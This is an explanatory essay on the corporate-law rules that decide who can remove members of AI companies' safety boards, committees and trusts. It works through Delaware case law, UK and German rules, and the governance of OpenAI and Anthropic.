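# Protecting Members of AI Safety Boards and Internal Oversight Bodies from Removal

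## What are AI safety oversight bodies, and who can remove their members?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have set up groups to check their safety decisions, such as whether a new model is ready for release. Some of these groups are committees of the company's board of directors. Others consist of employees who review test results, outsiders who advise or overrule the company, or trustees who hold special shares in it. The term "oversight body" covers all of these groups.

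Part of an overseer's job is to disagree with management (the chief executive and other senior executives, not the board of directors or the stockholders). A finding that a model is unsafe causes delay and expense for the company. If the executives who answer for that delay and expense can dismiss the person who made the finding, her oversight is a weak check on them. Removal protection is a rule that limits who may end a member's service early, on what grounds or by what procedure. How much protection an overseer can get depends largely on her position, because the law treats directors, trustees and employees very differently.

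An oversight body can fail without anyone dismissing individual members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, April 2023) describes two early collapses. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council one week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. At Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned after the company announced Taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them. No removal rule would have saved either body. Removal protection helps only when an overseer wants to stay and someone in the company wants them gone.

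### How a company is governed

A company's stockholders elect its directors, the directors appoint the executives, and the executives hire the employees. The details below come mainly from the law of Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do. Stockholders normally choose the directors at an annual meeting. The default rule is a plurality, so the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. Each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise.

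The charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, is the company's founding document, which it files with the state. The bylaws rank below the charter and set rules on matters such as meetings and officers. A bylaw may not conflict with the charter. Under the Delaware Code, the stockholders can always amend the bylaws, and the charter may give the directors the same power. If an overseer's protection appears only in a bylaw that the directors can amend, the directors can remove it.

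Removal mostly follows the same chain. Appointing and removing executives is a core function of a Delaware board, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018). A Massachusetts board may remove any officer at any time, with or without cause, under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 8.43*. In California, officers serve at the pleasure of the board unless the company's articles or bylaws provide otherwise, according to *Can Shareholders Elect Corporate Officers*.

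A majority of stockholders can remove a chief executive, but they may have to change the board first, which can take years. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the judge, Laster (2026), describes how this happened at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with ninety stores. Three sisters, who each held about 20 percent of the stock, fell out with their brother, the chief executive, who held about 28 percent. Over roughly five years, the sisters used their combined majority to replace three of his allies on the five-member board with independent outsiders. The three new directors suspended him in 2025 and later dismissed him. He argued that they had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters, but the court found that he had not proved it and upheld the dismissal.

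### Five positions and their default rules

AI safety overseers occupy five positions in or around this chain.

A *director* sits on the company's board and votes on its decisions. A *safety committee member* is a director who also serves on a board committee that oversees safety. A *trustee of a controlling trust* may have no seat on the board, but the trust holds shares with the power to elect directors. The best-known example is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects and removes a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A *member of an outside board* belongs to a body that is legally separate from the company and works with it under a contract or a similar arrangement. The usual model is Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. An *employee reviewer* works for the company and assesses its models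 or safety practices, alone or on an internal panel.

| Position | Who appoints by default | Who removes by default | Where a different rule can stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Stockholders | Stockholders, by majority vote, with or without cause | The charter, within limits that company law sets |
| Safety committee member | The board of directors | The board, which can take her off the committee while she stays a director | Charter, bylaws or a board resolution |
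| Trustee of a controlling trust | Whoever the trust agreement names | Whoever the trust agreement names | The trust agreement |
| Member of an outside board | Usually the company at first, later often the outside board itself | Whoever the outside board's own charter or contracts name | The outside board's own charter, its bylaws or the contracts |
| Employee reviewer | Management | Management, in the United States usually at will | Employment contract, company policy or employment law |

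Only directors have a default removal rule that a company statute spells out in full. The Delaware Code says how committee members are designated but not how they are removed, so the board's power to change a committee's membership follows from its power to fill it. A director on a safety committee can therefore lose her committee seat, the one that matters for safety, more easily than her board seat. The board can give her role in reviewing new models to a colleague with fewer objections while she remains a director with a vote on the full board.

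Company law has no standard rule on who can remove trustees and outside members. That depends on what the body's founders wrote down and on who can change it. The arrangement can have several layers. Meta's Oversight Board, as Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023, consisted of a trust and a limited liability company (LLC). Meta funded the trust and appointed its trustees. The trustees managed the LLC and appointed the board's members, whose contracts were with the LLC. Members therefore had no boss at Meta, but they depended on trustees whom Meta had chosen.

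### What management can and cannot do

A chief executive has no formal power, as chief executive, to remove a director. Even the other directors lack it. Generally only a stockholder vote can unseat a director in Delaware, however strong the evidence against her, as the law firm Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires* sets out. Her colleagues can call a special meeting of stockholders and argue for her removal, but they cannot vote her out themselves. (A court can remove a director in rare cases, after a criminal conviction or a judgment of disloyalty.)

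Management has less formal routes. An executive who owns stock can vote on directors like any other stockholder. The chief executive of Market Basket lost because his sisters held more votes than he did. A founder with a majority of the votes would have been safe and could have removed the directors who opposed him. He could have that majority without owning most of the company, since a charter can give each of his shares several votes.

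Management can also campaign for stockholders to remove a director. In *Dalby v. Kastner*, decided in August 2025, stockholders had voted a director out at the request of a fellow stockholder who seemed neutral but, as Thompson Hine reports, was a front for management and a faction of the board. The Delaware court voided the removal because the stockholders had not known this. The same vote might well have stood if management had disclosed its role, so the decision may protect directors only against hidden campaigns.

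Pressure from employees and others can also defeat a board that has the law on its side, as happened at Market Basket and OpenAI. An earlier board of Market Basket had already dismissed the same chief executive in 2014. With suppliers also on his side, he led a walkout of employees and a boycott by customers that lasted for weeks and, as Laster recounts, pushed the company close to bankruptcy. It ended when he and his sisters bought out the rival branch of the family for $1.6 billion and he returned to office. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees sided with him, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were on their way out. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, takes the episode as a sign that even a board with the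 power to override the chief executive may not be enough.

An employee reviewer lacks this distance from management. Her manager can usually dismiss her without a stockholder vote, a meeting or a public explanation, subject to her contract and employment law. Schuett and colleagues point out that senior management or the board of directors can also disband an internal body at their discretion. They also note that insiders get information more easily and understand better how the company works. Employees are therefore best placed to spot a problem early, even though they are often the easiest reviewers to dismiss.

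### At will, for cause, and non-renewal

A person serves *at will* if whoever has the power to remove her may do so at any time without giving a reason. Statutes often use the phrase "with or without cause" for this. Removal *for cause* is possible only on stated grounds such as misconduct, neglect of duty or incapacity. Disagreement with the overseer's judgment is not such a ground, which is the main reason to use this rule for an oversight body.

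How much a for-cause rule protects a member depends on what counts as cause. Nonprofit Issues' *Why should directors be removable “without cause”?*, which advises charities, argues against relying on cause at all because its definition is "almost always debatable". Theft clearly qualifies, but most disputes over AI safety would be harder to classify. For example, if a reviewer misses a release deadline because she insists on another round of tests, an executive could call that neglect of duty, while she could argue that her duty required the tests. If the rule lets the executive settle the question, it gives her little more than a right to be told why she was removed.

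*Non-renewal* means letting a member's term end without reappointing her, and it requires no cause. Short renewable terms can therefore weaken a strong rule against removal. Under the rules that Schuett and colleagues described in 2023, members of Meta's Oversight Board served three-year terms that were renewable twice, so a member who stayed for the full nine years would have faced two renewal decisions. A director who stands for election every year faces such a decision each time, and a guarantee against removal without cause protects her, at most, until the next annual meeting.

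Suppose an AI company appoints reviewers to an internal safety panel for one-year terms, and the executive in charge of products decides whether to reappoint them. Ten months into her term, a reviewer examines a model that the executive wants to launch ahead of a competitor. She finds that the tests for misuse are incomplete and thinks the launch should wait six weeks. If she writes this, the executive can appoint someone else when her term ends two months later, without dismissing her or even mentioning the report. She knows this as she drafts. She may still recommend the delay, but it is tempting to write that the model "would benefit from further testing after launch" instead. The directors who later read that report will not learn that an earlier draft was blunter.

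A for-cause rule would not help this reviewer, because nobody removes her. The threat works even if nobody carries it out, which makes it hard to detect from outside. If a company has never dropped a reviewer, its executives may tolerate dissent, or its reviewers may have learned not to voice it. The example is invented, but its conditions are realistic. When Caputo examined OpenAI's published safety framework in October 2024, the company's leadership appointed the members of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and membership rotated yearly. The framework listed no protections against removal, and the board depended on the group for its information.

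### Where the idea of tenure for AI overseers came from

Fixed terms and limits on removal have long protected judges and regulators. Proposals to use them in AI companies date back at least to April 2023, when Schuett and colleagues suggested that removing a member of an AI ethics board should require a special majority and a special reason, and that no member should lose her seat over a substantive decision. In October 2024 Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposed similar protections for employees. His model was independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and are removable only for cause. He suggested removal protections for OpenAI's internal safety teams, along with board approval of appointments and separate funding. The most explicit proposal is *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*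 (Yoshino and Lemos, July 2026), which urged AI companies to create independent bodies whose members have fixed, staggered terms and are "removable only for cause". Yoshino and Lemos are members of Meta's Oversight Board, so they know such a body from the inside but also have an interest in the reputation of the model they recommend. Neither they nor Caputo define cause. Schuett and colleagues come closest, giving a breach of the ethics board's own code of conduct or charter as an example. All three proposals concern ethics boards, outside bodies or employees, and none would give tenure to the company's own directors, who have the most power over management and whose removal company law regulates most closely.

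## Can company law make a director or committee member removable only for cause?

A Delaware company can make its directors removable only for cause if it has one of the board structures to which section 141(k) of the General Corporation Law gives that protection. A charter provision alone is not enough. No similar section protects committee seats, so a company that wants to protect them has to write its own rule, and the courts have not settled how much protection such a rule can give.

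### Section 141(k) step by step

Under the default rule in the Delaware Code, the holders of a majority of the shares that can vote in director elections may remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. Shares that aren't voted still count toward the total, so if stockholders with 60 percent of the shares take part, more than five-sixths of the votes cast have to favor removal. This makes removal difficult in a company with thousands of scattered stockholders, but a founder who holds most of the votes can remove a director alone.

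The most useful exception is for classified, or staggered, boards. A company may divide its directors into two or three groups and elect one group each year, so with three groups each director serves a three-year term. Stockholders can then remove a director mid-term only for cause, unless the charter waives this protection. The statutory section does not define cause.

A company may classify its board in its charter, an initial bylaw or a bylaw that the stockholders adopt, but the charter is safer for directors. A stockholder majority can repeal a bylaw and then remove the directors without cause. Stockholders can vote on a charter amendment only after the board proposes it. Even the charter does not guarantee protection if a director's own colleagues turn against her. In *Roven v. Cotter*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the board of Citadel Holding recommended that stockholders declassify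 the board and remove directors without cause. Alfred Roven, one of the directors, sued unsuccessfully to stop the plan.

The other exception applies to companies with cumulative voting, in which a stockholder may cast all her votes for one candidate. On a seven-seat board, each share carries seven votes, and holders of just over one-eighth of the shares can be sure of electing one director. If that many shares oppose a director's removal, the majority cannot remove her without cause. But this protection applies only when the majority is removing less than the whole board. A holder of 50.1 percent could remove all seven directors at once and then elect four of the seven replacements. Cumulative voting therefore helps a director backed by a loyal bloc of stockholders, which an AI safety expert may well not have.

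### Two clauses that the courts struck down

VAALCO Energy, an oil and gas producer, replaced its staggered board with annual elections in 2009 but kept a charter clause that allowed directors to be removed only for cause. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016), the clause went unchallenged until November 2015, when an activist group began collecting stockholders' written consents to replace a majority of the board. Stockholders sued, and in December Judge J. Travis Laster struck down the clause.

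VAALCO argued that a board with a single class could still count as classified, because the statute permits a company to divide its board into "1, 2 or 3 classes". Laster rejected this argument, according to the National Law Review. He also refused to treat section 141(k) as a default that a charter can change, calling it a "legislative statement of what Delaware law permits" (quoted in *Doubling Down on Plain Language*, 2017). An earlier Delaware decision, *Rohe v. Reliance Training Network* (2000), had rejected charter provisions that gave directors permanent tenure.

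*Declassified Board Requires Director Removal With or Without Cause* (Boiron and Werrett, 2016) reports that more than 175 public Delaware companies had the same invalid combination. An AI company could easily make the same mistake. If it promises its directors removal only for cause but elects them all every year, the promise probably won't protect them, and a director may learn this only when someone tries to remove her.

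Nutrisystem, a diet company, had a bylaw that required both cause and a two-thirds vote to remove a director, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Court Invalidates Supermajority Bylaw to Remove Directors Without Cause* (2017). After the VAALCO ruling, the company dropped the cause requirement but kept the two-thirds vote. Cole Schotz's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules on Unambiguous Director Removal Voting Requirements* reports that the company's lawyers argued in *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) that section 141(k) governs only whether stockholders need a reason and leaves the size of the majority open. The court disagreed because the statute gives the power of removal to the holders of a majority, and a bylaw cannot take it from them.

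A charter probably can require a two-thirds vote to remove a director. Zeberkiewicz and Norman (2017), in *Frechter v. Zier*, stress that Nutrisystem's bylaw imposed that requirement "on its own", without support in the charter. Another section of the Delaware statute lets a charter require a larger vote for any corporate action than the statute does. A two-thirds rule in the charter would stop a holder of 50.1 percent from removing a director mid-term, but not from voting her out at the next election.

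### Directors whom one class of shares elects

A charter may give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect some of the directors. Under section 141(k), only that class can remove those directors without cause, however many votes other stockholders hold. A company can use this rule to prevent its founder from removing several directors without cause, by issuing the class to someone else. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a class of this kind.

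The rule covers only "removal without cause". Removal for cause seems to fall under the section's opening sentence, which gives the power to the holders of a majority of the shares "entitled to vote at an election of directors". The more natural reading is that this means stockholders as a whole, who could then remove a class-elected director for cause even if her own class wants to keep her. The phrase could instead mean only the shares that elect the director in question, but then the special rule would be superfluous, because the opening sentence would already leave every removal to the class that elected the director.

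The charter could try to close this gap by also reserving removal for cause to the class, but relying on such a clause would be risky. In the VAALCO ruling, Laster treated the section as mandatory, and a charter that took away a power the section grants would invite the same objection. The gap may matter less than it seems, because the class can normally elect the successor. A founder who proved cause against a safety-minded director could therefore remove her but would not normally choose her replacement.

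The class that elects a director can also remove her at any time without cause. If the company places her in one of the groups of a classified board, however, the class too appears to need cause to remove her. The charter may give class-elected directors longer terms than their colleagues, and the Delaware Code sets no maximum length for those terms. A long term combined with removal only for cause is the closest thing to tenure that a Delaware director can have under the law.

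### What counts as cause, and who decides

Delaware's statute did not address the removal of directors until 1967, as the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in Roven's case, and it still leaves judges to decide what counts as cause. Seitz (1957) discusses that question most fully, in *Campbell v. Loew's, Incorporated*. Loew's, which owned the MGM film studio, had split between supporters of its president, Joseph Vogel, and supporters of a director, Joseph Tomlinson. Vogel called a stockholders' meeting to remove Tomlinson and his ally Stanley Meyer, and sent the stockholders a letter setting out his accusations against them.

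Seitz held that two of the accusations, wanting to take control of the company and failing to cooperate with the president, were not cause for removal. Embezzlement or passing trade secrets to a competitor clearly would be. The accusation of harassment was more difficult. Vogel alleged that the two men had moved into the company's building with lawyers and accountants, demanded records up to twenty years old and been rude to the staff, while Tomlinson sent the other directors daily letters full of serious charges. Seitz held that a "planned scheme of harassment" would justify removal if proved. He expressed no opinion on whether the charges were true and left the strength of the evidence to later proceedings.

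This decision is encouraging for AI safety overseers up to a point, because a director who votes against a launch or refuses to support the chief executive's plans has not given cause for removal. But a director who investigates management's safety claims will ask for old records, bring in outside experts and write letters that executives find unfair. Seitz allowed that a director may examine books and ask questions, but only until his conduct becomes "deliberately obstructive". An executive who wants to remove an overseer would naturally describe her work that way. A charter that protects overseers should therefore state what they may inspect, so that doing so cannot count as harassment.

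The removal procedure also protects directors. Before stockholders vote to remove a director for cause, she must receive specific charges, adequate notice and a chance to answer. In a large company, most stockholders vote by proxy, authorizing someone else to cast their votes. Seitz held that the director's defense must reach them before or with the first request for proxies, at the company's expense. Vogel had sent out only his own side and refused to hand over the list of stockholders, so the court barred him from using the proxies he had collected to remove the two men.

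Seitz cites an old Delaware decision, *Bruch v. National Guarantee Credit Corp.*, for the rule that directors cannot vote out a colleague, even for cause. The court reasoned in part that a board majority could otherwise expel directors elected by minority stockholders. Later attempts to remove directors indirectly have had little success. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* reports that in *Kurz v. Holbrook* (2010) the court struck down a bylaw that would have shrunk the board, because shrinking a board can force out sitting directors without a removal vote.

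A simpler way around the rule is to get a director's resignation in advance. The statute allows a resignation to take effect upon a future event, so a company could ask a new safety director to sign one that takes effect if, for example, the chief executive withdraws his confidence in her. She could probably revoke it, since the statute expressly provides for irrevocable resignations only when they depend on a director failing to win enough votes for reelection. But she would still know that the company expects her to leave if the chief executive withdraws his confidence.

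A board can also ask a court to remove a colleague, though this route poses little risk to an honest overseer. Under Section 225, a court must first have convicted her of a felony connected with her duties or found in an earlier case that she breached her duty of loyalty. The company, or a stockholder on its behalf, must then bring a new lawsuit and show that she acted in bad faith and that leaving her in office would irreparably harm the company. In *Shocking Technologies v. Michael* (2012), a company tried to skip the earlier case. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Discusses Director Removal Statute* reports that the judge had serious doubts about his power to remove a director without it.

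### A seven-seat board and a hostile majority holder

Suppose the founder and chief executive of an AI company holds 50.1 percent of the votes. Four of the company's seven directors have voted to delay a new model until it passes further tests, and the founder wants to replace them. How long this takes depends on the structure of the board.

| Board | When the founder can replace a majority | How |
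|---|---|---|
| Unclassified, all seven elected every year | Within days | He removes the directors without cause and elects others |
| Classified in groups of 3, 2 and 2 | At the second annual meeting | He waits for the terms of two groups to end |
| Four seats elected by a class that someone else holds | Never, unless the holder of the class cooperates or the charter changes | He can replace only the other three directors |

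Delaware stockholders can act by written consent unless the charter forbids it, so on the unclassified board the founder's signature is enough to remove the directors, and normally to fill their seats, without a meeting. If the charter forbids written consents, he has to wait for the next annual meeting unless he can call a special one.

On the classified board, no single group has four members, but any two groups together have at least four, so the founder needs two annual meetings to win a majority, whichever group comes up first. This takes him from just over a year, if the next meeting is a week away, to about two years, if the last one was yesterday. Two years is long enough to finish many safety tests, and the model in question may be obsolete by then. But an individual director may have much less time, because the founder can replace her next month if her group is up for election then.

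These answers assume that the board stays at seven seats. Under the Delaware Code, the bylaws set the size of the board unless the charter fixes it. If the charter doesn't, the founder can use his majority to amend the bylaws, add eight seats to the classified board and fill them himself. He then controls eight of fifteen seats without removing anyone. Vogel similarly planned to expand the Loew's board from thirteen directors to nineteen, and Seitz held that stockholders could fill the new seats between annual meetings. If four seats are class-elected, the founder needs only two new seats to hold a majority, five of nine.

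The charter has to fix the number of directors to preserve the protection shown in the table. A clause allowing only the board, or the class concerned, to fill new or vacant seats would also help. The founder cannot change these clauses alone, because the board has to propose any charter amendment. An amendment that adversely changes a class's special rights also needs that class's approval.

Class-elected seats offer the strongest protection against removal by the founder, but the directors in them depend entirely on whoever holds that class of shares. They can resist the founder for years if the holder is an independent trust, but may be removed within days if it is the founder's brother or a fund that wants the model on sale soon.

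### Why a committee seat is weaker

None of these rules protects a seat on a safety committee. Section 141(c) leaves the committee's membership to the board and requires no cause, notice or hearing for a change. Under the default voting rules, four directors on a board of seven are enough for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. Three directors can therefore replace the whole safety committee when three of their colleagues are away.

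A rule that protects only the members' seats would not stop the board from taking away the committee's work. A committee has only the powers that the bylaws or a board resolution give it, so the board can narrow its mandate or send new models to another committee. The committee cannot protect its own powers by amending the bylaws, because the statute forbids it to do so.

The charter can make a committee more secure by requiring more than a simple majority of directors for certain decisions. If changing the safety committee's membership or mandate takes six votes out of seven, any two directors, including the committee's own members, can block the change. A bylaw can also impose this rule, but that helps little if a majority of the directors can amend the bylaws. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others, and the extra votes count in committees too unless the charter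 or bylaws provide otherwise.

A stronger clause would take the choice of committee members away from the board, for example by reserving two seats for class-elected directors. Section 141(a) supports such a clause because it places the company's affairs under the board's direction "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the charter, and it lets the charter assign the board's powers to other people. But section 141(c), which gives the board the power to fill committees, contains no explicit exception for charter provisions. A court could conclude that the board must keep this power, though that seems the less likely outcome.

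### The Moelis litigation and contracts with stockholders

Instead of changing the charter, a company might promise by contract to keep certain people on a committee. The leading case involves Moelis & Company, an investment bank that signed an agreement with its founder, Ken Moelis, in 2014, one day before its shares began trading. The agreement required the board to get his prior consent for eighteen kinds of decision and to give the directors he named a proportionate share of the seats on every committee.

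Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held that the committee clause was invalid. Section 141(c) makes choosing committee members the board's job, and the clause mattered only when the board disagreed with the founder's choice. The judge added that the founder could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter, and that the company could even have issued him a "single golden share" with special rights. The judge also noted that a charter has limits, citing the *Rohe* decision as an example of what it cannot do.

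The decision alarmed companies with similar agreements, and within months the Delaware legislature added section 122(18) to the statute. "Notwithstanding" section 141(a), a company may now agree with current or prospective stockholders to restrict its own actions, to seek someone's consent before acting or to have its board act in a certain way. The contract still cannot do what the charter could not lawfully do, so a company whose board stands for election every year cannot use the new section to promise directors removal only for cause, contrary to section 141(k).

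In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the judgment in the Moelis case. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the plaintiff sued too late, in 2023, nine years after the agreement. Delay can be a defense when the challenged act is voidable, meaning it stands until a court annuls it, but not when the act is void, meaning it never had legal effect. The Supreme Court ruled that the agreement was voidable because the company could have lawfully achieved the same result through its charter.

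The court did not decide whether the committee clause was valid. Laster (2026) points out in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* that the founder had already given up his right to use that clause, to satisfy stock exchange rules. The 2024 opinion therefore remains the most detailed discussion of contracts over committee seats, but its judgment no longer stands. Section 122(18) does not fully answer the question either, because it overrides section 141(a), while the ruling on committees also relied on section 141(c). A contract over committee seats is probably valid now if the charter could contain the same clause, but section 141(c) leaves open whether it could.

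An AI company could use section 122(18) to promise a stockholder, such as a foundation or trust, that it will not change the safety committee without the stockholder's consent. This would benefit the committee's members, but because the promise would be made to the stockholder, the stockholder could waive it in return for something it wanted more. The members would probably have no right to object.

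The reversal may also affect clauses like VAALCO's. Under the new test, an arrangement is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve it. A company that wanted its directors removable only for cause could have adopted a classified board, so its invalid clause might now be voidable rather than void, and survive if nobody challenged it in time. The opposing argument is that no lawful structure combines ordinary annual elections with a general requirement of cause. The Goosehead case came close to addressing this question, because the plaintiff had also challenged a clause on removing directors in that company's charter, but the parties settled and left the clause unchanged. Laster approved the settlement in June 2026, but that approval is not a ruling that the clause is valid.

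### Nonprofits, the United Kingdom and Germany

Nonprofit corporations have more freedom to restrict removal. Section 141 applies to a Delaware corporation without stock, with "members" in place of "stockholders", "except as may be otherwise provided" in its charter. A nonprofit's charter can apparently require cause for removing a director even if the whole board is elected every year, which VAALCO's charter could not do. But many nonprofits have no separate members, and their directors choose their own successors. A director of such a nonprofit can be at risk of removal by her fellow directors, who could not remove her in an ordinary company.

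British law protects directors less. Under section 168 of the Companies Act 2006, stockholders can remove any director without cause by a simple majority of the votes cast at a meeting, whatever her contract provides. This is true even if the board is classified. The director is entitled to advance notice, to circulate a written reply and to speak at the meeting.

The one well-known way around the British rule is to give a director's shares extra votes on any resolution to remove him. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld such a clause in *Bushell v Faith* (1970). A brother and his two sisters each held 100 shares in a family company, and its articles, the British equivalent of a charter, tripled a director's votes on his own removal. When the sisters tried to remove their brother, he had 300 votes to their 200. Such a clause can make a director practically irremovable,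 even when there is good cause to remove him. It doesn't protect an overseer who owns no shares, though a company could issue her one for this purpose.

A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Nobody may sit on both. Stockholders need no cause to remove the supervisory board members they elected, but they do need three-quarters of the votes cast, unless the company's articles set a different majority. The supervisory board can also ask a court to remove one of its members for an important reason, such as a serious breach of duty. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, the employees elect half of the supervisory board, and the stockholders cannot remove those members.

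In a German company under these default rules, the founder with 50.1 percent of the votes could remove a supervisory board member on his own only if enough other stockholders did not vote that his votes made up three-quarters of those cast. Otherwise, he would have to wait for the member's term to end, which can take about five years.

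## How secure are the seats on OpenAI's board and safety committee?

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI has no stockholders, so nobody outside its board can vote a director out. But its directors can remove one another, and the board can change the membership of its Safety and Security Committee without giving a reason. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions that protect the committee's powers but don't protect its members from removal.

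### The dispute of November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three of them, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were founders of OpenAI, according to the article *Non-profit motives*. Altman was chief executive, and Brockman was president and chaired the board. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent of the company.

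OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity registry, contains the nonprofit's early bylaws. The bylaws made the directors the nonprofit's only members, with voting rights like those of stockholders. The directors elected one another every year and could remove a colleague at any time "with or without cause". A majority could do this by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, so four signatures were enough on a board of six. OpenAI may have amended these bylaws before 2023, but AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power* describes the same rule in its account of that year's board dispute.

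On November 17, 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he promptly quit the company. Fortune (2023) reports that Brockman had not known about the meeting beforehand, although he chaired the board.

A for-cause rule would have made it harder for the four directors to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. They would have needed evidence of misconduct by each man. If both had stayed on the board, it would have deadlocked three to three if one of the four changed their mind. A for-cause rule also protects executives who sit on the board, which matters when one of them is the person most in need of oversight.

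No outsider had a vote on these decisions. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, owned a minority share of the for-profit company and, as Bloomberg Law reported, had little say over the directors. Microsoft hired Altman almost immediately. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him, and Reuters reported on November 20 that investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, pushed to bring Altman and Brockman back, and the directors replaced her.

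The directors gave the public few details. An explanation quoted in a second article by Fortune (2023) attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. Employees who might have supported a decision about safety had little reason to think the dismissal was about safety.

Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after the board dismissed him. Of the six directors, only D'Angelo kept his seat, although he had voted with the majority to dismiss Altman. The new directors included Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Altman was back on the board by May 2024.

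Only directors could elect or remove directors, so the three who had opposed Altman and then left could not have lost their seats unless someone on their own side cooperated. They could have refused to leave, but they would then have controlled a company that was about to lose most of its staff to Microsoft, which a rule against removal could not have prevented.

### A committee that the board could rebuild at will

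OpenAI (2024) announced the Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024. Two leading safety researchers, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left that month, and Leike sharply criticized the company as he left. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman had dismantled OpenAI's AI safety team only weeks before the announcement. He joined the new committee with the directors Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman and five senior employees, so six of the nine members were Altman or people who worked for him. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

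Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined in June, and OpenAI later added Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, while Altman was still a member. The larger change came on September 16, when OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) described an "independent Board oversight committee" with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed. The committee, along with the full board, could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns.

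Removing Altman made the committee more independent, and the board could do it quickly because no member had tenure. If the board had promised the original nine members that they could be removed only for cause, it could not have dropped Altman four months later simply because a chief executive should not oversee himself. An AI company should therefore settle who belongs on an oversight body before it makes the members hard to remove. OpenAI has changed the membership but has published nothing to show that it has made members harder to remove, and the board could remove Kolter the same way it removed Altman.

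### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance stockholders' interests with a public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a 26 percent stake. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities, but each agreed not to in return for commitments. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded them in a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, and Delaware issued its statement a day later.

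The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, points to a clause in the company's charter that also lets two-thirds of the stockholders remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

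Investors could use this clause to remove a director who put safety first, but that would be difficult. If the foundation votes its 26 percent against the removal, about 90 percent of the other shares have to favor it. Even if the removal succeeds, the foundation chooses the successor. The clause may also conflict with section 141(k), under which only the foundation, as the holder of Class N, could remove these directors without cause.

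The safety committee belongs to the foundation, where investors have no vote. Under the memorandum, the company must give the committee a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security matters, committee members and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' profits.

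The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. At least one other foundation director had to be off the company's board by late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Without this rule, Kolter, the chair, would have been the only foundation director with no duties to the company.

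OpenAI also agreed to warn the attorneys general of certain changes. California must get at least 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The memorandum requires "advance notice" of a material change to the committee's authority but doesn't specify how many days. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Delaware's notice rule less precisely, as covering "significant changes in corporate governance".

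Neither the California memorandum nor Delaware's published list of conditions limits the removal of committee members. They set no terms of office and don't require cause, a special majority or a hearing before a member is removed. California's memorandum named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, and Delaware's list qualifies his role with "initially", so neither guarantees that he will stay. Not For Private Gain's (2026) detailed comparison of OpenAI's conduct with both agreements also mentions no protection from removal.

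OpenAI's duty to notify California of changes to the committee's authority does not clearly cover changes to its membership. OpenAI would have to give notice before taking away the committee's power to stop a release, but apparently not before replacing all its members. Delaware's looser wording could cover a complete replacement, though probably not the departure of one member.

### Who could replace the chair

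By mid-September 2026 the foundation's board had eleven directors. Nine of them also sat on the company's board. The exceptions were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined.

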